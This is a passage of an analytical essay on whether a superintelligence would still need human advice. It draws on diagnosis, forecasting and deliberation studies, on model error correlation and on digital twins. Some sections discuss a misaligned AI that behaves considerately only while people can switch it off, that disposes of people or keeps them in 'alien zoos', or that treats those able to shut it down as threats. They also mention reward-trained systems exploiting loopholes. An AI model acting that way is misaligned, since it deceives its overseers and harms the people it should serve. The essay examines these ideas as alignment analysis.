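*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to advice. The study used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians from an online platform for medical professionals. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. A computer then combined the physicians' and models' diagnoses. The physicians didn't see the models' answers or make the final decision.

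The method gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the physicians or the model had been on a separate set of cases. Suppose the weights are equal, and a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists only the blood clot. Pneumonia gets one point and the blood clot gets one and a half in total, so the blood clot ranks first.

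Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five models together outperformed 85% of individual physicians. Adding a single physician's diagnosis still improved the results of every model. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place.

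This worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, particularly when they were wrong. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so points added up for correct answers but were spread across different wrong ones. In the formula, this means the correlation between physicians' and models' errors was low enough for the less accurate side to receive some weight.

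Larger groups of physicians helped more, but five physicians together missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, fewer than any single model did. The gain from adding five physicians to one model therefore doesn't show people improving a more capable machine. Adding one physician is a better test, because most of the models were better than the average physician.

That gain was smallest for the best model. All five models are now well out of date, so one physician would probably add less to a current model than to any of them. The test may also have exaggerated the benefit, because the platform chose cases partly for their educational value, which probably excluded many easy ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the measured gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. However, the physicians worked from the same text as the models, and a physician who examined a patient in person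 might notice something the text left out.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model cannot have learned them in training. AI has also improved very quickly at it. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that people still outperformed AI models, but projected that AI could overtake its wider community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

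On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. The questions included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

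The cup does not settle whether people or AI systems forecast better, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions cover only about four months. Stronger evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, meaning that it could no longer detect a statistical difference between them. Its writer, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

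The same author still thinks that AI generally has worse judgement than people, because it lacks the sense of how things usually turn out that people get from experience. But he now believes that judgement matters less in forecasting than he once thought, because people often rely on it when they have no time for a full analysis. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. If he is right, some of what looked like a special human contribution was a substitute for analysis that people had no time to do.

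Two equally accurate forecasters with different errors do better together than either does alone, so an AI that has matched people in forecasting tournaments might still benefit from their forecasts. Human forecasters already use AI for research, which makes it hard to tell how much people and AI each contributed to the results.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) combined human and machine predictions in the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and had language models predict which project in every possible pair would raise more. They gave the same task and information to 346 managers with experience evaluating business proposals, and had three trained investors rank all the projects.

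A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and got about 60% right. Combining the model with the investor gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combining the two best models gave 0.77, but there were only 30 projects, so this small improvement could easily be due to chance.

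Csaszar and colleagues' study supports the conclusion that adding a person without adjusting for accuracy can make a good forecast worse, but the combined score does not prove that the investor's views were worthless. The study used simple averaging and voting rules, and a weaker judge with as much influence as a stronger one will often make the result worse. Bates and Granger's formula would have given the investor less weight, and perhaps none.

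The managers' results also suggest that a crowd that does poorly on an overall measure may still be good at the part of the task that matters for a given decision. Their pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real one, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that raised most. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The managers mostly confused mediocre projects with one another, and those mistakes would cost a funder little. However, a few very successful projects dominated the total, so a different set of 30 might have produced a different result.

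### Chess

Csaszar and colleagues compare their results with the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov later promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer, and for some years these partnerships were stronger than a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which some of their opponents were grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at choosing which positions their computers should examine and at comparing the answers.

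Chess programs have since become so strong that human help in choosing moves has lost most of its value. A person improves a program's play only if she recognises and corrects its bad moves more often than she overrules its good ones. As the program's mistakes become rarer and harder to see, overruling it starts to do more harm than good. This history shows that people can be useful to a machine that beats them and then stop being useful as it improves. It is not a controlled experiment, however, because the programs, the players and the time limits all changed over the same period.

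Chess is an especially easy case for machines because its goal is fixed and both players can see the whole board. Csaszar and colleagues similarly warn that business strategy covers many different decisions, while chess is a single, well-defined game.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Weighting human and machine judgments correctly requires knowing how often each has been wrong and how often both were wrong together. Diagnosis and short-term forecasting provide this record when the true diagnosis or outcome becomes known. Even then, weights estimated from a limited record often do no better than a simple average. For many important decisions, there is little or no such record.

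Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this rigorously. A superintelligence might forecast the distant future far better than people, but its record could not quickly show this. A city planning a flood barrier, for example, may not learn for fifty years whether its estimate of the sea level was right, which is too late to help with the decision.

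Other forecasts can never be checked. If a city asks how a congestion charge would change its traffic and then rejects the charge, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought it was improving gradually but remained behind the best superforecasters. Most decisions depend on comparing what would happen under different choices, so AI's success in ordinary forecasting may overstate how well it would make decisions.

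In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people and AI did worse together than the better of the two did alone when they chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better together by 0.19 standard deviations. That gain was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine parts that need insight, where people were stronger, with routine parts that AI could fill in. Their explanation fits the AI systems of 2020 to 2023, but on this account people would have a lasting role only if machines stayed weaker at the parts that need insight.

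Some decisions have no correct answer apart from what people want. If half the residents of a street want a playground and half want parking spaces, neither half is wrong, and averaging their views brings no one closer to the truth. Hong and Page's theorem does not cover this case either, because it assumes that everyone ranks the solutions the same way. Romaniega points out that political philosophers do not generally share this assumption. If a machine predicted the residents' votes, their actual votes would determine whether the prediction was right.

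### What would change with a superintelligence

Bates and Granger's formula applies to a superintelligence as much as to any other forecaster, but the numbers from today's experiments may not, because none of the AI systems tested was a superintelligence. The physicians, investors and managers also had roughly the same written information as the models, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who have information the machine lacks.

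Such knowledge would matter even if people were worse on average. Suppose a resident near the planned railway knows that the area's largest employer intends to move away. Her general estimates of passenger numbers may be terrible, but her error about the employer's plans could be smaller than the machine's. Zöller and colleagues had to give all physicians the same weight, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. A superintelligence could set a different weight for each person and each question. It might ignore the resident on most questions but rely heavily on her about the employer's plans.

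A superintelligence would also be better able than the people in most of the experiments to judge when to take advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when the stronger judge was human and had the final say. If the reason is that stronger judges know better whose answer to trust, a machine that was stronger than people might gain by consulting them and then deciding for itself. Very few of the experiments tested that arrangement. If it worked, that would be a reason to use people as advisers, but not to give them the final decision when accuracy is the only aim.

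How much people could contribute would also depend on how different their errors remained from the machine's. If they formed their opinions by asking the machine, their errors would become more correlated with its own, and their advice would become less useful. If the machine could build other minds whose errors differed from its own, it might get the same correction from them.

A superintelligence could also misjudge its own accuracy. In the railway example, suppose the machine's typical error is 1,000 passengers but it believes the figure is 500. It would give the crowd a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.24, and would cut its error variance by about 5% instead of 16%. On questions with quick answers, it would soon notice that it was wrong more often than it expected. In decisions about a flood barrier or a new constitution, it might give people too little weight for decades before any result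 showed the mistake.

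## Could a superintelligence get the same benefit without people?

A superintelligence that wanted diverse perspectives could build other AIs instead of consulting people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They question whether a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives at all, but argue that if it did, it could design a wide range of AI minds that would be "far more diverse than humans" and take much less energy to run. If they are right, the third step of the argument fails, because the best decentralised arrangement would contain only machines.

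Opinions are only one of the things people can offer. A superintelligence might replace them in four ways:

1. It could build AI minds that think differently from one another.
2. It could build models of people and question the models.
3. It could use sensors and experiments in place of local informants.
4. It could learn what people know once, store it and stop asking.

### Useful is not the same as best

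In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose goal is as much symmetry as possible. It could get more symmetry by rearranging people's atoms into more symmetrical objects, or into factories that made such objects faster, than by looking after people for their symmetrical bodies and the symmetrical things they make, such as car wheels. Even if it valued human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and keep the clones wherever that took the fewest resources.

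The hopeful conclusion therefore requires more than people being useful. People have to be the best means to the AI's goal, the people now alive have to be the best people for the purpose, and a free and healthy life has to be the best way of keeping them. Chickens meet only the first condition. They are the most efficient way we have to make eggs, but farmers have replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with breeds that lay faster, and factory farms keep these birds in miserable conditions to save money.

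A superintelligence could consult both people and other machines, even if the machines were more accurate, because a less accurate adviser still deserves some weight if her errors differ enough from the others'. The value of consulting people would depend on how much they added to the machines' advice and what resources it took to ask them. A misaligned superintelligence might count all the land and energy that people use among those resources, but an aligned one would not, since it would want people to live well whether or not it needed their advice.

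Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI would alone. That fits the experiments in which a person makes the final decision. But in Zöller and colleagues' study, a computer combined the answers, and including physicians still improved accuracy.

### Varied AI minds

Today's AI models are more alike than you might expect from the number of companies making them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

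Random choice is a low bar, however, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, added a comparison with people. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. He then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine models, using the formula

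n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding any number of equally similar models could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions. But his method favours people, because it treats the majority's answer as the truth. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as correct.

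Other studies suggest that using models from more companies does little to fix the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Lucky guesses could account for part of that figure, but it also suggests that a judge able to recognise a good answer could get much more from the group than a vote does.

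Models' forecasts seem to show even more similarity. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models, all now old, 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because when an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, so even forecasters with nothing in common tend to err in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research that used different questions.

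When a question has no single right answer, researchers compare how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. They also scored how close different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Average scores for pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

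Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic. They do find a real but smaller tendency for models to repeat one another. They also note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so judging whether the models were unusually repetitive requires human answers to the same requests.

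*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared how similar answers were across different models and across different people in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.750 for models and 0.657 for people, and the models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque. However, the models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from a single model. Some of the gap may therefore reflect length and format.

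None of this shows how varied AI minds could be if someone designed them to differ. Developers train today's models on much of the same text and then teach them a similar idea of what a helpful answer looks like. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models keep much of the variety of human speech until developers train them to follow instructions. Researchers have begun to train for variety too, as in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025). Rewording a request also has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write like a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became more varied on several measures, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

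The similarity of today's models therefore looks like a result of how people build them, not a limit on machines in general. Yudkowsky and Soares give no evidence that designed minds would be more varied than people, but the expectation is reasonable because software doesn't have to share one basic design, as human brains do. Still, variety alone is easy to produce. The smallest models in Davey and colleagues' study looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they wrote nonsense.

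Useful variety is harder, because a superintelligence would need minds that were right where it was wrong, and it would not know where that was. If it chose designs by its own judgement, it might prefer minds that would make the same mistakes. People have an advantage because the superintelligence did not design them, but they are not fully independent of it if it learned from their writing. Across five topics, Spiro found that the models overestimated and underestimated events in much the same pattern as human forecasters had before ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that the models inherited human biases, though five topics are too few to prove it.

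A superintelligence could reduce the problem by training minds on different data, choosing some of their features at random, and testing them on questions whose answers became known later. Until it knew that this had worked, it would be sensible to use people as an extra check, which it could do by asking a few thousand of them well-chosen questions.

### Models of people

A superintelligence might not learn what people want from a varied set of AI minds, so it might also build models of people. Researchers already build such models, called digital twins, each of which uses one person's answers to some questions to predict her answers to others.

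*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises two well-known attempts. J. S. Park and colleagues built twins from interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 when they were also given survey answers, while twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. On economic games, the score was 0.66. The other project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of 2,058 Americans. Their accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 after adjusting for people not always giving the same answer twice. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88).

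Such scores can make twins look better than they are. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for close answers. If a person rates a product 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.7, although it has missed how much she likes the product. The twins closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect answers, and they did not significantly outperform twins given only demographic information. The full twins' answers also varied less than those of real people.

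In more recent tests, too, twins were better at imitating a typical person than a particular one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that predictions of people's personality scores mostly stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a persona can give plausible answers and still get individuals, subgroups or a study's conclusions wrong.

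For some decisions, a superintelligence would need only a model of a typical person. A model of average commuters might be enough to set bus fares, but it wouldn't reliably predict whether one patient would accept a risky operation. A superintelligence could build much better twins by using more data about each person and drawing better inferences from it, and nothing in these studies suggests that twins are already as good as they can get.

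Even a very good model would need checking against real people from time to time, particularly on questions that nobody had faced before. But this would not take many people. A random sample of about 9,600 is enough to estimate what share of a population would say yes to a question, to within one percentage point, 95% of the time. The required sample is practically the same size whether the population is one million or eight billion.

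### Sensors and experiments

There is less evidence about replacing people as sources of local facts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people will "just slow you down" in building a power plant or designing an experiment, but they don't discuss facts that people on site already know.

Asking people is most useful when a question comes up rarely or concerns a past that nobody recorded. Suppose a superintelligence wants to know which of 10,000 village roads flood. Installing a $200 water gauge on each road would cost $2 million, while paying one resident per road $5 to answer would cost $50,000. The gauges would also record no floods until the next heavy rain, while a resident may remember the past thirty years. But if the superintelligence needs a reading every hour to direct traffic, gauges soon become much cheaper than asking.

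Experiments have a similar drawback. A machine could plant a new variety of wheat instead of asking a farmer whether it would survive in her soil, but thinking faster would not make the wheat grow faster. Even if the machine planted a thousand plots at once to try many varieties in the same season, it would still have to wait until harvest for an answer the farmer might have given in a minute.

Even if sensors became cheap enough to replace these answers, an aligned superintelligence might still have a reason to ask people. It could probably learn how a family spends its evenings by putting microphones in the living room, but the family might prefer to answer questions.

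### Knowledge collected once

Once a resident has told a superintelligence which years the road flooded, it has no reason to ask again. Language models already work partly this way. Developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, and they now answer questions without consulting the people who wrote it.

How long stored knowledge stays useful depends on what it is about. A recipe for an alloy can stay useful for centuries, but a list of which shopkeepers give credit will soon be out of date. If a tenth of the facts about a town changed every year, less than half of a stored description would still be right after seven years. To keep the description accurate, a superintelligence would have to ask people again or use sensors.

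Skills also develop through use, but a machine that had learned a skill could keep practising it without people. Its version of the skill might develop differently from the human one, but the difference would matter only if the human version turned out better.

People could make this kind of collection difficult. If someone knows that a superintelligence will stop paying her once she has explained everything, she has a good reason to explain slowly or leave something out. To get around this, it could offer her a large payment in advance or a share of later profits, or it could learn by watching her work. Her bargaining power would last only until the superintelligence had learned enough, and she could not take back what she had already told it.

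### People who keep surprising the machine

Stored knowledge would be least adequate if people kept producing something new. *AI Needs Us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore preserve humanity. The post says that any model of people always leaves something out, as a map does, and that some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run.

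The post illustrates this with a calculation about billiards by the physicist Michael Berry. Predicting a ball's ninth collision would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every particle in the universe. Human society must be much harder to predict than a game of billiards.

This is a limit in principle, so greater intelligence would not remove it. But few decisions need perfect predictions. Weather forecasts are useful even though nobody can predict the exact path of every gust, and a person's own answers last month are an imperfect guide to her answers today. The post replies that a rare event or a small invention could upset a rough model of society. That is a problem for a machine that lives among billions of people, but not for one that has got rid of them, because it would no longer need to predict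 them.

Unpredictability does not make something worth studying, either. One commenter pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by the same argument a superintelligence would build ever larger computers, perhaps out of human atoms. The post's author answered that it would prefer to study more complex things. The commenter replied that it could create things far more interesting than people, who were never designed to be interesting. The argument therefore works only if the superintelligence is curious about people in particular.

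Another commenter accepted that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but thought it could do without them afterwards. When the author insisted that a simulation can never be perfect, the commenter suggested that the AI could check its results in a kind of alien zoo, where real people would live ordinary lives on a planet with a partly fake sky. There might be thousands of such planets, so many people would exist, but somebody else would control their worlds.

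The post also raises a moral problem, which it takes from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation detailed enough to predict people might contain conscious beings, and switching it off would then be like killing them. This would restrain only an AI that cared about such beings.

Rare talent is a better reason to want large numbers of people. A sample of 9,600 people would have only about a 1% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. If a superintelligence valued the unexpected things that such people do, it would want many people and would have to leave them fairly free. This holds only if it valued those things more than anything similar that its own varied minds could produce.

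### Experience from the inside

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (Morris, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that, like a plant, can supply its own energy without consuming other living things, and so has little reason to fight over resources. Morris expects this AI to seek knowledge, and argues that human experience is a kind of knowledge it could not get by observing people from outside.

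Morris's main example is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary learns every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees a blue sky, she seems to learn what blue looks like. Morris claims that a machine, even if it had experiences, could not check whether they gave it the same insights as human ones. Since it could not tell what would be lost if humanity disappeared, she argues, its safest policy would be to preserve us.

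The argument doesn't clearly show how experience would improve decisions. If seeing blue changes what Mary says or does, a machine can learn from that. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how her experience could improve any decision the machine makes. Morris would reply that nobody can measure the value of experience from outside, so the machine should be cautious. But the same caution would apply to bats, octopuses and every other creature that might have experiences, as well as all the minds the machine could create with the same resources.

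Morris gives people a better position than the other replies do. She argues that each person's perspective is unique and that forcing people to share what they know would destroy the conditions in which they produce it. If so, a few captives would be a poor substitute for a large, free population. However, her evidence that people need autonomy comes from human psychology and does not show that a superintelligence would need what autonomous people produce. She also makes an exception for people who threaten the AI's existence, autonomy or ability to learn, which might well include anyone with the power to switch it off.

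### People as a backup

Vernor Vinge suggested that people could rebuild the machines after a disaster. His suggestion depends on people and machines failing in different ways, not on people giving good advice. A computer virus or a solar storm might disable machines around the world but leave most people alive, and a pandemic might do the reverse.

But human survivors might build a successor with different goals, which would be of little use to a superintelligence that wanted its own goals to outlast it. After a disaster caused by machines, they might decide not to build one at all. Copies of the superintelligence in sealed bunkers or on distant spacecraft would preserve its goals and could restart much sooner than people could rebuild it. If it wanted people as a further backup, it might not have to keep them alive. One contributor to the forum discussion in which Vinge's view appeared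 thought that storing detailed scans of humanity would take few resources compared with those of the solar system.

Vinge's other point, that it is very hard to remove every dependency from a complex system, is most convincing early on. The first superintelligence would probably run on chips from factories that people operate, with electricity from power stations that people repair. It might not discover some of the jobs people did for it until nobody did them. It could identify these jobs safely by running one factory, then one region, without human workers and watching for failures.

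During that period, a superintelligence would need far more than a small sample of people. Making advanced chips takes a large industrial society, including the farmers, drivers and teachers who support the engineers. Ten thousand survivors might take centuries to build a chip factory. The need to keep such a society running is the best practical reason for a superintelligence to leave billions of people alone, but it would no longer apply once machines could make and repair one another.

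## Would its goals or its design give people a part anyway?

A superintelligence that no longer needed people to keep it running might still include them because of what it was trying to achieve, or because its builders had made them part of it. An arrangement can only be better or worse for some goal. A school timetable that keeps heating costs as low as possible may please the school's accountant and be hopeless for parents who work. So anyone who says that decentralised decisions are superior has to say what they are superior for, and the answer depends on what kind of superintelligence exists:

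- A misaligned system would consult people only while this served its own ends.
- For an aligned system, what people want would be part of the problem it had to solve.
- A network of people and machines would have people in it from the start.

### A system with other goals

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) retells Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might ask engineers where to find good steel if asking produced more paperclips than any other use of its time, but it would have no reason to ask whether anybody wanted more paperclips.

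A misaligned machine might still look considerate for years, because it would gain by asking people's permission and taking their advice while they could switch it off. An aligned machine would ask too, so consulting people is weak evidence about a system's goals. Their behavior would differ once the misaligned machine had nothing to lose by ignoring people.

Heylighen doubts that a machine with one overriding goal could be very intelligent. No agent can examine every possible course of action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. People cope because they have many values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, which direct their attention to what matters and balance one another. Heylighen argues that a machine that judged everything by the number of paperclips would lack this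 guidance and have too many options to search. He also thinks that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that a model designing a paperclip factory would therefore never suggest using people as raw material.

Chess counts against Heylighen's argument. Chess programs have a single goal, and they beat every human player after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, because they can estimate how promising a position is. Similarly, a paperclip machine could estimate how promising a plan is. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work for only one type of problem. But a superintelligence, by definition, would perform extremely well in virtually all areas, so it would need good shortcuts in all of them, whatever its goal.

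Heylighen's point about language models applies best to systems that only imitate human writing. Developers can also train AI by rewarding results, and he describes how systems trained this way exploit loopholes in the measures of their success. If he is right that models absorb human values from text, a superintelligence would be less dangerous than Bostrom feared. It would also already know some of what people could tell it.

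### Finding out what people want

People cannot give an aligned superintelligence a complete list of what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot that he would still want to eat. Heylighen argues that most human values are like Midas's wish for food, because people rely on them without noticing and so cannot state them in full. Somebody buying a kettle may care about its price, safety, looks and effect on the environment, but probably couldn't say whether safety matters three times as much as looks or one and a half times as much.

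People's wants also conflict. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

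A superintelligence could have predicted much more accurately how long each patient would live with a new kidney. But it could not have determined from those predictions alone how to weigh ten extra years for one patient against another's more urgent need. It would have had to learn what people thought about that trade-off, or work it out from what they valued elsewhere.

Assistance games, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues developed, give a machine a reason to ask. In such a game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing for certain what they are. Suppose a machine that looks after a family's garden is thinking of felling an old tree that blocks the light. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the family would be glad, which would be worth $100 to them, and a 40% chance that they love the tree, in which case felling it would do $200 of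 harm. Its options have these expected values:

- fell the tree without asking: 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $200 = −$20
- leave the tree alone: $0
- ask, and fell the tree only if the family agrees: 0.6 × $100 = $60

Asking is worthwhile if the family's time and trouble amount to less than $60. But if the machine were 99% sure that the family would be glad, felling the tree without asking would be worth $97 and asking first $99, so asking would add only $2. An assistance game gives people a part as long as the machine is unsure what they want, and a superintelligence might quickly become sure of many things.

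Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, relies even less on asking people what they want. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where the results agreed. It would use information from human minds to work this out, but nobody would vote. If people objected to the result, the AI could answer that wiser versions of them would approve, and they would have no easy way to check.

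Alignment is therefore a strong reason to learn from people what they want, but a weaker reason to give them the right to make decisions. A superintelligence might learn most of what it needed by watching what people do, reading what they write and questioning simulated people.

### Predicting a vote

The Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, shows both how useful such predictions can be and what they leave out. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, designed it to find common ground in small groups of people who disagree, and published their experiments with it in 2024.

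Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person writes a short opinion. One language model then drafts a set of statements (for example, 32) that might express the group's view, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winners. The participants rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the one they like best, and the system produces a revised set for them to rank. In the experiments, this took about 15 minutes per question.

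*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

An election among predicted voters shows how a machine can infer what people want without giving them a vote. But the participants' criticism still improved the result. Statements that the machine had revised in response to it won more approval, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put into them. The groups were also less divided after the discussion, so a machine that acted on their original opinions would have been following views that some of them no longer held.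 A superintelligence might predict how a discussion would change people's minds, but if it acted without holding the discussion, it would be acting on opinions that nobody yet held.

A machine also needs a rule for combining people's views. Suppose three residents rate two plans for a park out of ten:

| Plan | Asha | Tom | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

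Plan A has the higher total rating, but plan B wins under a rule that counts only the least satisfied person's rating, because Lena gives plan B a 5 and plan A a 1. According to Tessler and colleagues, rules of both kinds were tried in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The machine itself uses rankings, under which plan A would win by two votes to one.

People can gain less easily by exaggerating when they rank plans than when they rate them. If the plan with the higher total rating won, Lena could rate plan A at 0 and plan B at 10, and plan B would win by 22 to 18. In a vote between the two plans, exaggerating wouldn't help her, since she already ranks plan B first. But a superintelligence that predicted everyone's ratings perfectly still couldn't tell from them which rule to use. The choice depends on how much a group owes the people who lose, and people disagree about that too.

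A system can also change how much each group's wishes count without anyone having decided that it should. The Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers after reading people's opinions, but tended to give minorities more weight than that after reading people's criticisms. Some people would welcome this change and others would call it unfair.

Agreement may also be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to work out their views together. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes a practical limit: the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed, but does not inform them. Residents who don't know that part of a park floods every spring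 could agree to put the playground there.

The largest obstacle to using such discussions everywhere is people's time. *Habermolt* (2026), which concerns AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that AI has made mediation faster but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. At 15 minutes per question, someone who spent two hours a day on this could take part in only eight decisions a day, while a superintelligence running a city might make thousands. Representatives would solve this by predicting what their owners would say. The owners would then take part mainly by giving instructions or noticing a representative's mistakes.

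### Who has the right to decide

Even if a poll could predict an election perfectly, few people would agree to cancel the vote. The poll would give the same information as the result, but an election also gives the winner authority. A decision is legitimate if the people who must live with it have good reason to accept that whoever made it had the right to make it. A decision can have either legitimacy or accuracy without the other.

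Suppose human judges reach the wrong verdict in five of every hundred trials, and a machine would do so in only two. On accuracy alone, the machine should decide. People might still want a human judge because she lives under the same laws as the defendant, other people can remove her if she abuses her position, and she may understand what a sentence will mean to him. But keeping her would mean three more wrong verdicts in every hundred trials, and the people who suffer from them may think that is too many.

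An aligned superintelligence would have to take both sides seriously. It might show the judge evidence she had overlooked and leave the verdict to her. That could reduce her mistakes, but if she always followed its suggestions, she would have only formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

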